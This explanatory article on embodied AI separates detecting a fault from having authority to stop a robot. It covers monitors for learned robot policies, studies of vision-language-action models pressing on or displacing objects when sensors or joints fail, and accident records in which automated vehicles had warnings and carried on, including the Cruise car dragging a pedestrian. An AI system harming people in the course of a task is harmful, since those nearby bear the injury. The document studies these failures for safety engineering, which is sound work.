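# Why logging a fault does not stop a robot: detection, control authority and fail-safe design in embodied AI

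## Detecting a fault and being able to act on it

Fault detection in robotics means noticing that a sensor, motor or program has stopped working properly. Responding to the fault is a separate function, and a robot can be excellent at detecting faults without having any response to them. This gap matters most in embodied AI, where learned programs control machines that move, because a wrong output can make the machine push something or fall.

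In a hypothetical example, a robot arm presses a bearing into a housing. A force sensor at the wrist measures how hard the arm is pushing, and a learned program uses the measurement to decide when to stop. Partway through the stroke, the sensor fails, but the software that reads it keeps passing on the last value it received, a light push well below the target. This is a frozen reading, a value that has stopped updating but that the software still delivers as current. A second program detects that no new measurement has arrived and logs an error with the correct time and sensor name. The arm keeps pressing despite the logged error, because the last recorded force indicates that the bearing is not yet in place.

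Two routes lead away from the sensor:

- force sensor → policy → controller → motors
- force sensor → monitor → log

The policy is the learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot commands. In many recent robots it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a large pretrained model that maps camera images and a text instruction to robot actions. A VLA often issues an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot carries out in order. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, reports that one such VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, took 0.073 seconds per request and produced 109.7 commands a second. That works out to eight commands per request.

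The controller sits below the policy and is usually a conventional program. It turns each command into motor effort and corrects small errors at a much higher rate than the policy makes decisions. One robot hand in the same survey made new decisions ten times a second, while its position controller ran a thousand times a second. The command path is the route from the policy through the controllers to the motors.

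A monitor is any component that checks the sensors, policy or robot for faults, whatever it does next. In the example, the monitor sits outside the command path and writes its output to a file. No arrow in the second route ends at the policy, the controller or the motors, so a faster monitor or a more detailed log entry would not change the force on the bearing. Gao and colleagues write that "detection alone cannot prevent harm without timely and feasible intervention."

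The route from monitor to log has a well-known counterpart in the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for robot software. Open Robotics' *Diagnostic System for Robots Running ROS*, which Henkel (2024) dates to November 2010 in *How is my robot*, is a standard for reporting hardware health. Each hardware component publishes its name, a message and one of three levels (OK, Warn or Error), by default once a second. Error means that the component cannot be relied on to work correctly. An operator watches the messages on a screen, and a recorder stores them for later analysis.

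Open Robotics adds, under the heading of improper usage, "This is not going to halt the system in any way." Unsafe conditions need to be handled separately. In the standard's example, a motor error on the PR2, a two-armed research robot, halts all the motors and also sends an Error message, but the halt and the message travel separately. A developer could write a program that reads the diagnostic messages and stops the arm, but the messages may be stale and may cross unreliable connections, so the stop could come late or fail. ROS Index, the catalogue of ROS software, still describes the diagnostics packages as a way to make hardware information available to users and operators.

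### Two senses of observability

Engineers who want to know more about a robot's condition often ask for better observability, a word with two histories. The older sense comes from the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who introduced it for linear dynamic systems. Write the system's internal state as *x*, the input as *u* and the sensor output as *y*:

ẋ = *Ax* + *Bu*,  *y* = *Cx*

Here *A* describes how the state evolves on its own, *B* how the input affects it, and *C* what the sensors measure. The system is observable if the record of inputs and outputs is enough to work out the state. If the state has *n* components, the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

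Suppose a cart on a rail is driven by a motor that accelerates it, and its state consists of its position and velocity. A position sensor makes the cart observable, because velocity can be calculated from changes in position. A velocity sensor alone does not, because however long it records, its readings show only how far the cart has moved and not where it started.

Kálmán's theory pairs observability with controllability, the ability to steer the state by choosing inputs. The test for controllability uses *B*, *AB* and so on, up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*. It does not involve the matrix *C*, and the test for observability does not involve *B*. If the cart's motor is disconnected, *B* becomes zero and no input can move the cart, but its full state can still be worked out from the position sensor. Knowing the state and being able to change it are therefore mathematically independent properties.

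The newer sense of observability comes from software engineering, where it means the ability to understand a running system from the data it emits: logs (records of events), metrics (numbers over time) and traces (the path of one request through many programs). Formant's *Defining observability for robotics*, a page by a company that sells such tools, applies the idea to robots and argues that text logs and simple metrics don't give enough information about them. An engineer who wants to know why a robot lost its way also needs maps, video and the robot's estimated position. Formant says engineers can use the data to diagnose failures, or the robot can use it to support automated recovery. Only automated recovery can help while the arm is still pressing, and it needs a component that turns the data into a command.

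For a robot with a fault, both senses of observability concern how well someone can determine the robot's condition from its recorded signals. The pressing arm may be quite observable. Its motors have to work harder as the bearing resists, so the joint torques can carry information about the contact force even after the wrist sensor has failed. More observability of either kind would improve the log entry.

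### What control authority means

In aerospace, control authority is a physical measure of how much turning effect an aircraft's control surfaces or a spacecraft's thrusters can produce, compared with what the manoeuvre needs. An elevator loses authority as an aircraft slows, because less air flows over it, and eventually the pilot can pull the stick all the way back without raising the nose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robot systems, uses the term in much the same way when it says that changing a robot arm's tool or payload alters the arm's inertia, braking distance and control authority.

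Authority can also mean permission. Gao and colleagues define "intervention authority" as what determines who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. A monitor's control authority is similar. It is the power to halt, limit or replace a command before the motors carry it out. Controllability, by contrast, is whether any input could steer the robot, regardless of who chooses that input. The pressing arm stays controllable throughout because its motors are strong and its brakes are sound, but the monitor has no control authority because it isn't connected to either.

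A monitor with permission to stop a robot may still lack the physical means to do so. If the payload is too heavy for the brake, the arm will keep moving even when the monitor applies the brake at the right moment.

### Levels of authority

Several arrangements fall between logging a fault and cutting the power. They differ in what has to happen after the monitor detects the fault.

| Level | What the monitor does | What must still act before the motion changes |
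|---|---|---|
| Record | Writes the fault to a log | A person must read the log and then stop the robot |
| Alert a person | Raises a light, sound or message | The person must notice, understand and reach a control |
| Block | Withholds the proposed command | The controller must stop when no command comes |
| Limit | Caps the speed, force or reach of the command | The controller must carry out the reduced command |
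| Replace | Sends a different command | The controller and motors must carry out the substitute |
| Remove motor power | Opens the power circuit | Brakes or friction must bring the robot to rest |

An alert helps only if a person can act on it within the time to harm, which is the time from a fault to its first harmful effect if nothing intervenes. Gao and colleagues note that when handing control to a human takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait during the handover.

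Blocking new commands may not stop an arm from applying force, because many position controllers hold their last target when no new one arrives. If that target is slightly below the surface of the bearing, the arm will stand still and keep pushing.

How long a block lasts also matters. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a set of conditions before and after each action. If a condition is violated, the monitor records the time, action and condition, and signals an immediate halt. It then rejects every later action, so the planning program cannot override the halt. *Arm stops abruptly at "fast" velocity*, a thread on the forum of the robot maker Hello Robot, describes a mobile robot whose arm stops when motor torque passes a fixed threshold, but only until a new position command arrives. This suits a person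 who sends one command and watches, but a policy that sends commands continuously would end the stop almost immediately.

Limiting or replacing a command requires a component on the command path. One such component, a safety filter, changes a proposed command only as much as needed to satisfy stated limits. In a runtime assurance architecture, a trusted monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a simpler trusted one. In either case, someone has to choose a fallback, which is what the robot does in place of the blocked command. The fallback should lead to a safe state, a condition the robot can reach and hold without causing harm. Removing power requires the least from software, but Gao and colleagues point out that it may release a load or destabilise the robot.

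The level of authority can depend on a configuration value. On Mecademic robot arms, the user sets torque thresholds with one command and uses another to choose how the arm responds when torque exceeds them. Two identical arms with the same thresholds can therefore respond differently to the same collision, so anyone assessing the system has to check both settings.

One kind of repair is not in the table because it acts on the policy's inputs. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) studied a walking policy on the four-legged Go2 robot. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second in one gyroscope signal prevented walking in all 16 test episodes. A separate diagnostic model ranks the suspicious inputs and guides their repair, while the original policy still produces every action. Such a layer can change the robot's motion by changing what the policy receives, but it cannot block the policy's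 commands.

### Four combinations

Detection and authority can each be present or absent, which gives four arrangements.

| | Can change the motion | Cannot change the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the fault | A torque monitor that stops the arm | The pressing arm's monitor; ROS diagnostics |
| Does not detect the fault | A clutch that slips above a set force | An arm with no fault check and no force limit |

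*Collision Detection*, a page from the industrial robot maker FANUC America, describes a product of the first type. The system monitors disturbance torque, the part of the motor load not due to the planned motion, and stops the arm immediately when it detects a collision.

Many monitors for learned policies detect failures but leave the response to other components. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) keeps five running numbers for each of a set of the policy's internal features and combines them all into one score. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row, but takes no other action. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents its failure detector as one monitoring component in a broader system, which may include hardware constraints or higher-level supervision.

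The clutch is unusual because it contains no sensor or program. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clutches and mechanical stops among the parts that can limit force independently of perception and planning. With a slipping clutch in the tool, the arm with the dead sensor would press no harder than the set force. But the clutch would not reveal the fault, and the arm would go on to the next bearing with the same frozen reading. The force limit would also be the same for a steel housing as for a plastic one that cracks at half that force.

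Detection and authority are independent, so an experiment can hold detection fixed and add authority. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, using a VLA on three manipulation tasks, including opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate. They injected six faults, four that distorted the motion commands and two that pushed the robot's hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the robot left a defined workspace. The monitor raised an alarm in 76.11% of the 180 faulty runs, both when the alarm did nothing and when it triggered a stop that set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes. The stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19.

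In one run without the stop, the alarm came at step 154 and the arm still left the workspace at step 206, so the 52 steps of warning made no difference. In most runs where the monitor gave no advance warning, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could accumulate. None of the six faults was a dead sensor, so the percentages do not apply to the pressing arm. The comparison still isolates the effect of connecting the monitor to the brakes, which accounted for most of the benefit.

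Giving a monitor authority to intervene can also bring no benefit, or do harm. An arm that jerks sideways with the bearing half seated could do more damage than one that only logs the fault. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for VLAs as rules for intervening, across 15 combinations of monitor and test setting. The monitors passed the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts, but when judged by the outcomes of their interventions, none of the 15 combinations did better than never intervening. Keeping the same alarm but changing the intervention it triggered could improve the outcome, though not by enough to make the monitor worthwhile overall. *Body and Soul* (2026) also examined what happens after an alert and identified recovery as the bottleneck.

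## What a learned policy does when a sensor fails

Most learned policies have no mechanism for stopping by themselves when a sensor fails, so a monitor's lack of control authority matters more than it otherwise would.

### Why the policy carries on

At each decision, a policy computes

*a* = π(*o*, *l*)

where *o* is the observation (camera images and sensor readings), *l* is the instruction and *a* is the resulting action or action chunk. The function π is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions, and it returns an action for any observation of the right size. An all-black image is a grid of zeros, so the network can process it like any other image. Standing still is one of the actions the network can return, but it will do so only if training has linked standing still to similar inputs. Developers usually train on demonstrations recorded with working equipment, which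 contain no examples of what to do when a sensor dies.

A frozen reading is harder to recognise than a black image because it was correct a moment earlier. Four newtons is an ordinary force during a pressing task, and a gripper above a bowl is an ordinary image. The only sign of the fault is that the reading stays the same when it should change, and a policy that receives only the latest reading has no earlier one to compare it with.

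A monitor may have made the comparison and set a fault flag, *z*. But *z* is not part of the policy's inputs, *o* and *l*, so the policy computes the same action whether or not the flag is set. For the flag to affect the motion, a developer has to add it to the policy's inputs, use it to alter an existing input, or let it change or block the command after the policy issues it.

The same thing happens when the fault is in a motor. *CAPABLE* (2026), which presents a method for correcting a VLA's actions after such a fault, describes the VLA as unaffected. It keeps issuing actions that make sense for the task, and the arm keeps moving, but no longer in the way the policy assumes. Something outside the policy therefore has to halt the robot, which *CAPABLE* describes as the usual practice once a fault is detected.

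### A force loop with a frozen sensor

A simple force controller shows what a frozen reading can do to an arm in contact. Suppose the controller sets the arm's speed in proportion to the missing force:

*v* = (*F*target − *F*measured) / *b*

The arm's speed is the force shortfall divided by the damping *b*. Suppose the target is 10 N and the damping is 1000 N·s/m. Just before contact, the sensor correctly reads 0, so the arm advances at 10/1000 = 0.01 m/s, or 10 mm/s.

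Once the arm touches the part, the two behave roughly like a spring. If the stiffness *k* is 20 N/mm, every millimetre of advance adds 20 N, and the contact force *F* grows at the rate *kv*. With a healthy sensor, the measured force equals the true force, so

d*F*/d*t* = (*k*/*b*)(*F*target − *F*)

The force starts rising at 200 N/s, but the arm slows as the shortfall shrinks. The solution is *F*(*t*) = *F*target(1 − e^(−*kt*/*b*)), where *b*/*k* is 0.05 seconds. The force reaches 6.3 N after 0.05 seconds and 9.5 N after 0.15 seconds, then settles at 10 N.

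Now freeze the reading at some value *F*stuck. The equation becomes

d*F*/d*t* = (*k*/*b*)(*F*target − *F*stuck)

The true force has disappeared from the right-hand side, so however hard the arm presses, its speed stays the same.

| Sensor reading | Arm speed | Contact force |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the true force | Falls from 10 mm/s to zero | Settles at 10 N |
| Stuck at 0 N | 10 mm/s forward | Grows by 200 N/s |
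| Stuck at 4 N | 6 mm/s forward | Grows by 120 N/s |
| Stuck at 10 N | Zero | Stays where it is |
| Stuck at 12 N | 2 mm/s backward | Falls until contact is lost |

The danger depends on the value at which the reading froze. The arm stands still if the reading froze at the target value, and the force rises fastest if it froze just before contact. The arm pressing the bearing resembles the 4 N row, because its last reading was a light push below the target. Its force would grow until the motors reached their limit, something broke, or something else stopped the arm. The rate of growth determines how much time there is to intervene.

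A learned policy doesn't contain this formula. Its response to force depends on its training, and it may have other evidence of contact, such as a camera view of the bearing. The force also depends on the lower-level controller. Some controllers measure each new target from the arm's current position, so a blocked arm would push with a roughly steady force instead of an ever-growing one. As with the formula, though, if the frozen reading was the only way contact force could affect the policy's commands, the feedback loop is broken and the commands no longer depend on the force.

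### Frozen and black cameras

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how two vision-language-action models (VLAs), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, behave when a camera fails. The models controlled a simulated arm on tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation. Each model received a text instruction and an image from each of two cameras, one overlooking the scene and one on the wrist. The main results come from versions that also received proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own hand position and finger opening.

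The researchers interfered with one camera and left the other inputs working. In a blackout, the camera's image turned completely black. In a freeze, the policy kept receiving the image captured when the fault began, while the simulation continued. The table gives results for faults present from the start of the episode, with 150 episodes in each condition. Sustained force means that the largest contact force on the robot stayed above 100 N for at least five consecutive steps, about a quarter of a second.

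| Camera input | π0.5: task success | π0.5: sustained force | GR00T: task success | GR00T: sustained force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both healthy | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 1.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 36.7% | 7.3% | 16.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

With π0.5, a frozen wrist camera image led to sustained force in 36.0% of episodes, compared with none when the image was black or the camera was healthy. The robot also displaced a surrounding object by more than 2 cm in 42.7% of episodes with the frozen image, compared with 5.3% with the black one. Much of this difference does not appear in success rates. For example, GR00T almost always failed its task with either wrist camera fault, but the frozen image produced sustained force more than eight times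 as often as the black one.

The force measure includes contact between parts of the robot itself, and the researchers did not record which surfaces were touching, so an episode counted in the 36.0% may involve the arm pressing on a table, an object or its own body. The timing of the failure also made a large difference. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 69.3% of its tasks, and sustained force occurred in only 2.0% of episodes. The bearing arm's sensor fails partway through the job, so the 36.0% does not estimate how often that arm would do damage.

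π0.5 dropped the object more often when the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed than when the image froze (4.0% of episodes against 2.0%). Without proprioception, the gap was much wider, at 28.7% against 6.7%.

The commands explain part of the difference between the two faults. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with that of the command from a matching healthy episode, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. With a frozen wrist camera, the median similarity was at least 0.99 over the first 20 steps (one second). By steps 50 to 79 it had fallen to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T. The frozen image was still fairly accurate at first, but it became less so as the arm moved, and the policy's commands came to have little relation to the task.

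The commands did not shrink much, though. π0.5's commands averaged 0.65 in size with the frozen wrist camera and 0.76 with working cameras, in the policy's own units. A monitor that checked only the commands would have detected little wrong in the first second. After that, it would have recorded movements of fairly ordinary size in the wrong directions.

Proprioception did not solve the problem either. With the wrist camera frozen from the start, π0.5 touched things other than its target in 19.5% of steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it. With proprioception, the policy was combining current information about its hand with an outdated image of what the hand was approaching.

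### Attempts to make the policy cope

Suh and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to train π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of training samples. Although the training used only black images, it also helped with frozen ones. Blacking out the scene camera in training raised the success rate with that camera frozen from 2.7% to 53.0%, and doing the same for the wrist camera raised it from 0.0% to 30.0%. In the version without proprioception, wrist-camera training reduced excessive joint speeds when the image froze but increased unintended contact from 5.91% to 9.98% of steps.

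The second remedy, which needed no retraining, used a simple detector to find images that were entirely black or exact repeats. It then replaced the policy's internal representation of the faulty camera's image with an average taken from normal images. With the scene camera frozen from the start, the replacement raised success from 9 to 102 episodes out of 150 and reduced unintended contact. With a black scene camera, it raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes in which the robot displaced a surrounding object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the blackout had been suppressing movement, and that the policy may have treated the replacement as a valid observation and started moving again without current information.

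A repair that works at the start of a task may do harm if the fault comes later. When the wrist camera froze around the time of the grasp, the unmodified policy succeeded in 103 of 150 episodes, and the replacement cut that to 71.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained π0.5 on some outdated images, with or without the missing fault flag, an extra input that marked each camera's image as current or old. With a frozen wrist camera, the policy succeeded in 1 of 50 trials without the flag and 5 of 50 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. A longer training run produced no significant gain either. These policies completed fewer than half of their tasks even with working cameras, so a better one might make more use of a flag. The result still shows that connecting a flag to the policy isn't enough; the policy also has to learn during training how to respond to it.

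### From simulation to a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the camera faults on a WidowX, a small physical robot arm. π0.5 controlled the arm, which had to put a block in a bowl, and each condition had ten trials. The arm succeeded in all ten with healthy cameras, nine with the scene camera black and five with it frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera was black or frozen. As in simulation, wrist-camera faults did the most harm, and the arm sometimes completed the task without executing it cleanly. In two of the nine successful trials with the scene camera black, it touched something other than its target.

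The real arm only partly matched the simulation. Freezing often drove the simulated arm close to its joint limits, but it did not do so consistently on the real arm. Protections in the real setup could explain some of the difference. The controller capped the size of each commanded step and kept the joints within set limits, and an operator ended some failed trials early. The WidowX results include no contact forces, so the evidence for sustained force comes only from simulation.

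None of the main runs included a monitor, so they show only what the policies did with faulty images. The claim that logging the fault would have changed nothing is an inference, but a safe one as long as the log is not connected to the policy or the controller.

### Policies with no force reading, or no use for it

Cameras show only indirectly how hard an arm is pressing. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) studied force information using a real arm that reached into a crowded cabinet and pulled out a target object with a suction cup. They trained policies on 100 human demonstrations. One policy received touch-sensor readings and an estimate of the overall contact force, while a baseline received zeros in their place. Each made 40 attempts.

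The researchers then counted how often the arm failed to react after the contact force exceeded a limit, set at 6 N for any single point on the touch sensors and about 26 N for the overall force. A reaction counted as failed if the arm's tip moved less than 0.5 cm in the following 0.8 seconds. The baseline failed 412 times, and the policy with force information failed 22 times.

In these failures the arm mostly held its position and kept applying the load rather than pushing further. The count is of moments, not separate accidents, and the baseline had more moments in which to fail because it ran out of time more often. The baseline had also never had force readings, so its behaviour differs from that of a policy whose sensor fails mid-task. But the pressing arm is in a similar situation once its reading freezes, because a large contact force no longer changes its force input.

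A working force sensor doesn't guarantee a reaction either. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) reports almost 2,500 trials on a real arm with a wrist force sensor. It describes a failed plug insertion and a failed key insertion, neither of which involved a sensor fault. The plug was slightly misaligned, and the force built up as the arm pressed it against the rim of the socket. In the key insertion, the policy missed the sharp rise in force that marks the end of the lock and kept pushing.

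Parés-Morlans and colleagues checked whether the policies used the force readings by replacing the readings with random noise during both training and testing. TA-VLA, an existing design, showed no statistically significant drop in success on any of the three tasks. ForceVLA, another existing design, got significantly worse only at inserting the key, where its success rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. The researchers' own design, FACT, fell from 60.0% to 5.0% on the key and from 75.0% to 17.5% on pressing a button, so it evidently relied on the force readings.

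Anyone assessing the bearing robot therefore has to find out whether its policy uses the force reading. If it doesn't, the frozen sensor may make little difference to the motion, but a working sensor wouldn't have stopped the arm at the right moment either.

Other studies trace the problem to how feedback and force commands pass between the policy and the controller. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a policy that produced enough force to insert a plug but had no feedback on how the arm had carried out its commands. The policy could not distinguish the plug sliding into the hole from the plug hitting the plate around it, so it often pushed hard while the plug was misaligned, and the plug jammed.

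*Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) tested a humanoid robot whose policy normally reads contact forces and tells the controller how much force to apply. The full system succeeded in 24 of 30 trials (80%). Without the force readings, success fell to 66.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Success fell further below the full system's rate, to 36.7%, when the policy kept the readings but the controller did not receive its force commands. The policy could still sense resistance, but could respond only by changing the robot's pose.

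### Faults in the joints

A robot can also have accurate sensors and a damaged body. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) impaired one joint of a simulated arm at a time by locking it, restricting its range or increasing its friction. The policy's command reached the arm unchanged, but the arm carried it out differently. The next camera image then showed a position that the policy had not been trained to expect, and the error grew from step to step.

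With one joint locked, π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.6% to 48.4%. The rate ranged from 0% for one joint near the base to 86.9% for one near the hand. Locking a joint may have made some tasks physically impossible, but that can't explain the whole drop. When friction was increased instead, the arm could still reach every position, yet average success was only 55.1% at the highest setting.

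Jo and colleagues also let the policy run with a locked joint for a set number of steps and then repaired the joint. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards. By then the arm was in positions far from those the policy had been trained on, and repairing the joint was no longer enough for it to recover. This is a reason to intervene early, even if the fault has not yet caused any damage.

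Identifying the failed joint was not enough either. The researchers told a conventional correction method which joint was locked, and it calculated the best available movement for the remaining joints. Average success fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.8%. Their learned correction, which also used the recent history of the motion, raised the average from 48.4% to 55.2%. On a real arm with either of two joints locked, π0.5 failed every trial without this correction and succeeded in most trials with it. All of these results measure task success, so they don't show how often a damaged arm hit or crushed something.

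### The search for a documented case

The experiments show that policies keep issuing commands under faults, but none reproduces the full bearing example, in which a force-sensor fault is logged and the arm keeps pressing. A web search found no real accident of that kind, although a single search cannot rule one out.

The nearest case is a 1984 death described in the CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. A robot pinned a die-cast operator against a safety pole, stalled against his body and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next workstation could not see him and went to look only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The report mentions no sensor fault, and the robot long predates learned policies.

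According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, a 44-year-old worker at a car-parts factory in Chakan, India, died when a "sensor snag" led to a robot falling on him. The entry is weak evidence because it doesn't establish what the sensor did or whether any software had recorded a fault.

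## Accidents in which the machine had a warning and went on

Road and air accidents leave fuller records than factory accidents because the machines carry recorders and outside investigators examine the data. In three well-documented cases, a machine had useful information and carried on: a test car in Arizona, a driverless taxi in San Francisco and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft case began with a faulty sensor. In the two car crashes, investigators found no failed sensor, and the information was about a person in the road.

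### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the seconds before the crash in detail.

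| Seconds before impact | Speed | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 mph | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no conflict |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
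| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Switches back to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ends the delay, sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | Disengages as the operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alarm because it was already planning a right turn. The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore had no record of her walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

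Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

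When the delay ended, a second rule had the car brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The response was therefore weaker when a crash had become unavoidable, even though hard braking would have reduced the speed of impact.

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. If it had begun braking immediately, within its normal limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because the jerk limit made the braking force build up so slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These rough calculations ignore brake lag and any extra distance the woman would have walked.

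The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not prioritize between two competing braking commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the system for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

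In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's system recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later, so most of the difference in outcome came from what each system was allowed to do with the brakes.

The operator had full authority over the car throughout, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera.

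When Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on because engineers had moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and set rules for which braking command took priority. Each car again carried two people, and a chime sounded if a camera detected that the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds.

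Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those tests do not show whether the delay had been preventing many false stops at 45 mph.

### Cruise's driverless taxi in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her trapped underneath.

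Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. The timeline below comes from Exponent's report.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
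| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres from its first stop |

The car detected the collision correctly. Its response depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the position of the object it had been tracking just before impact. By then the woman was so low and so close to the car that its lidar (laser distance) sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car.

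A front collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the system treated a side collision as less serious, so the car began to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. A mislabelled lane edge on its map caused the system to reject that position, so the car moved forward to find another.

Exponent called the mistaken identification of a side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. It also noted that the car's failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person.

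The car's left-side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The driving system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel no longer turned at the same rate as the others. A check on the car's own condition detected the mismatch and ended the dragging by stopping the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The check limited the harm because it had authority to stop the car, although it had no information about the person underneath.

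Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines of the two commissioned reports. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard bumps, but Quinn Emanuel could not interview the remote staff to confirm this. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their approval before moving again. Its first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to assess the situation.

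The reports are less conclusive about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if it had requested braking by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs. The car had tracked the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph before it braked.

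The full video from the car was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had processed the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had dragged the woman, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. At those meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators.

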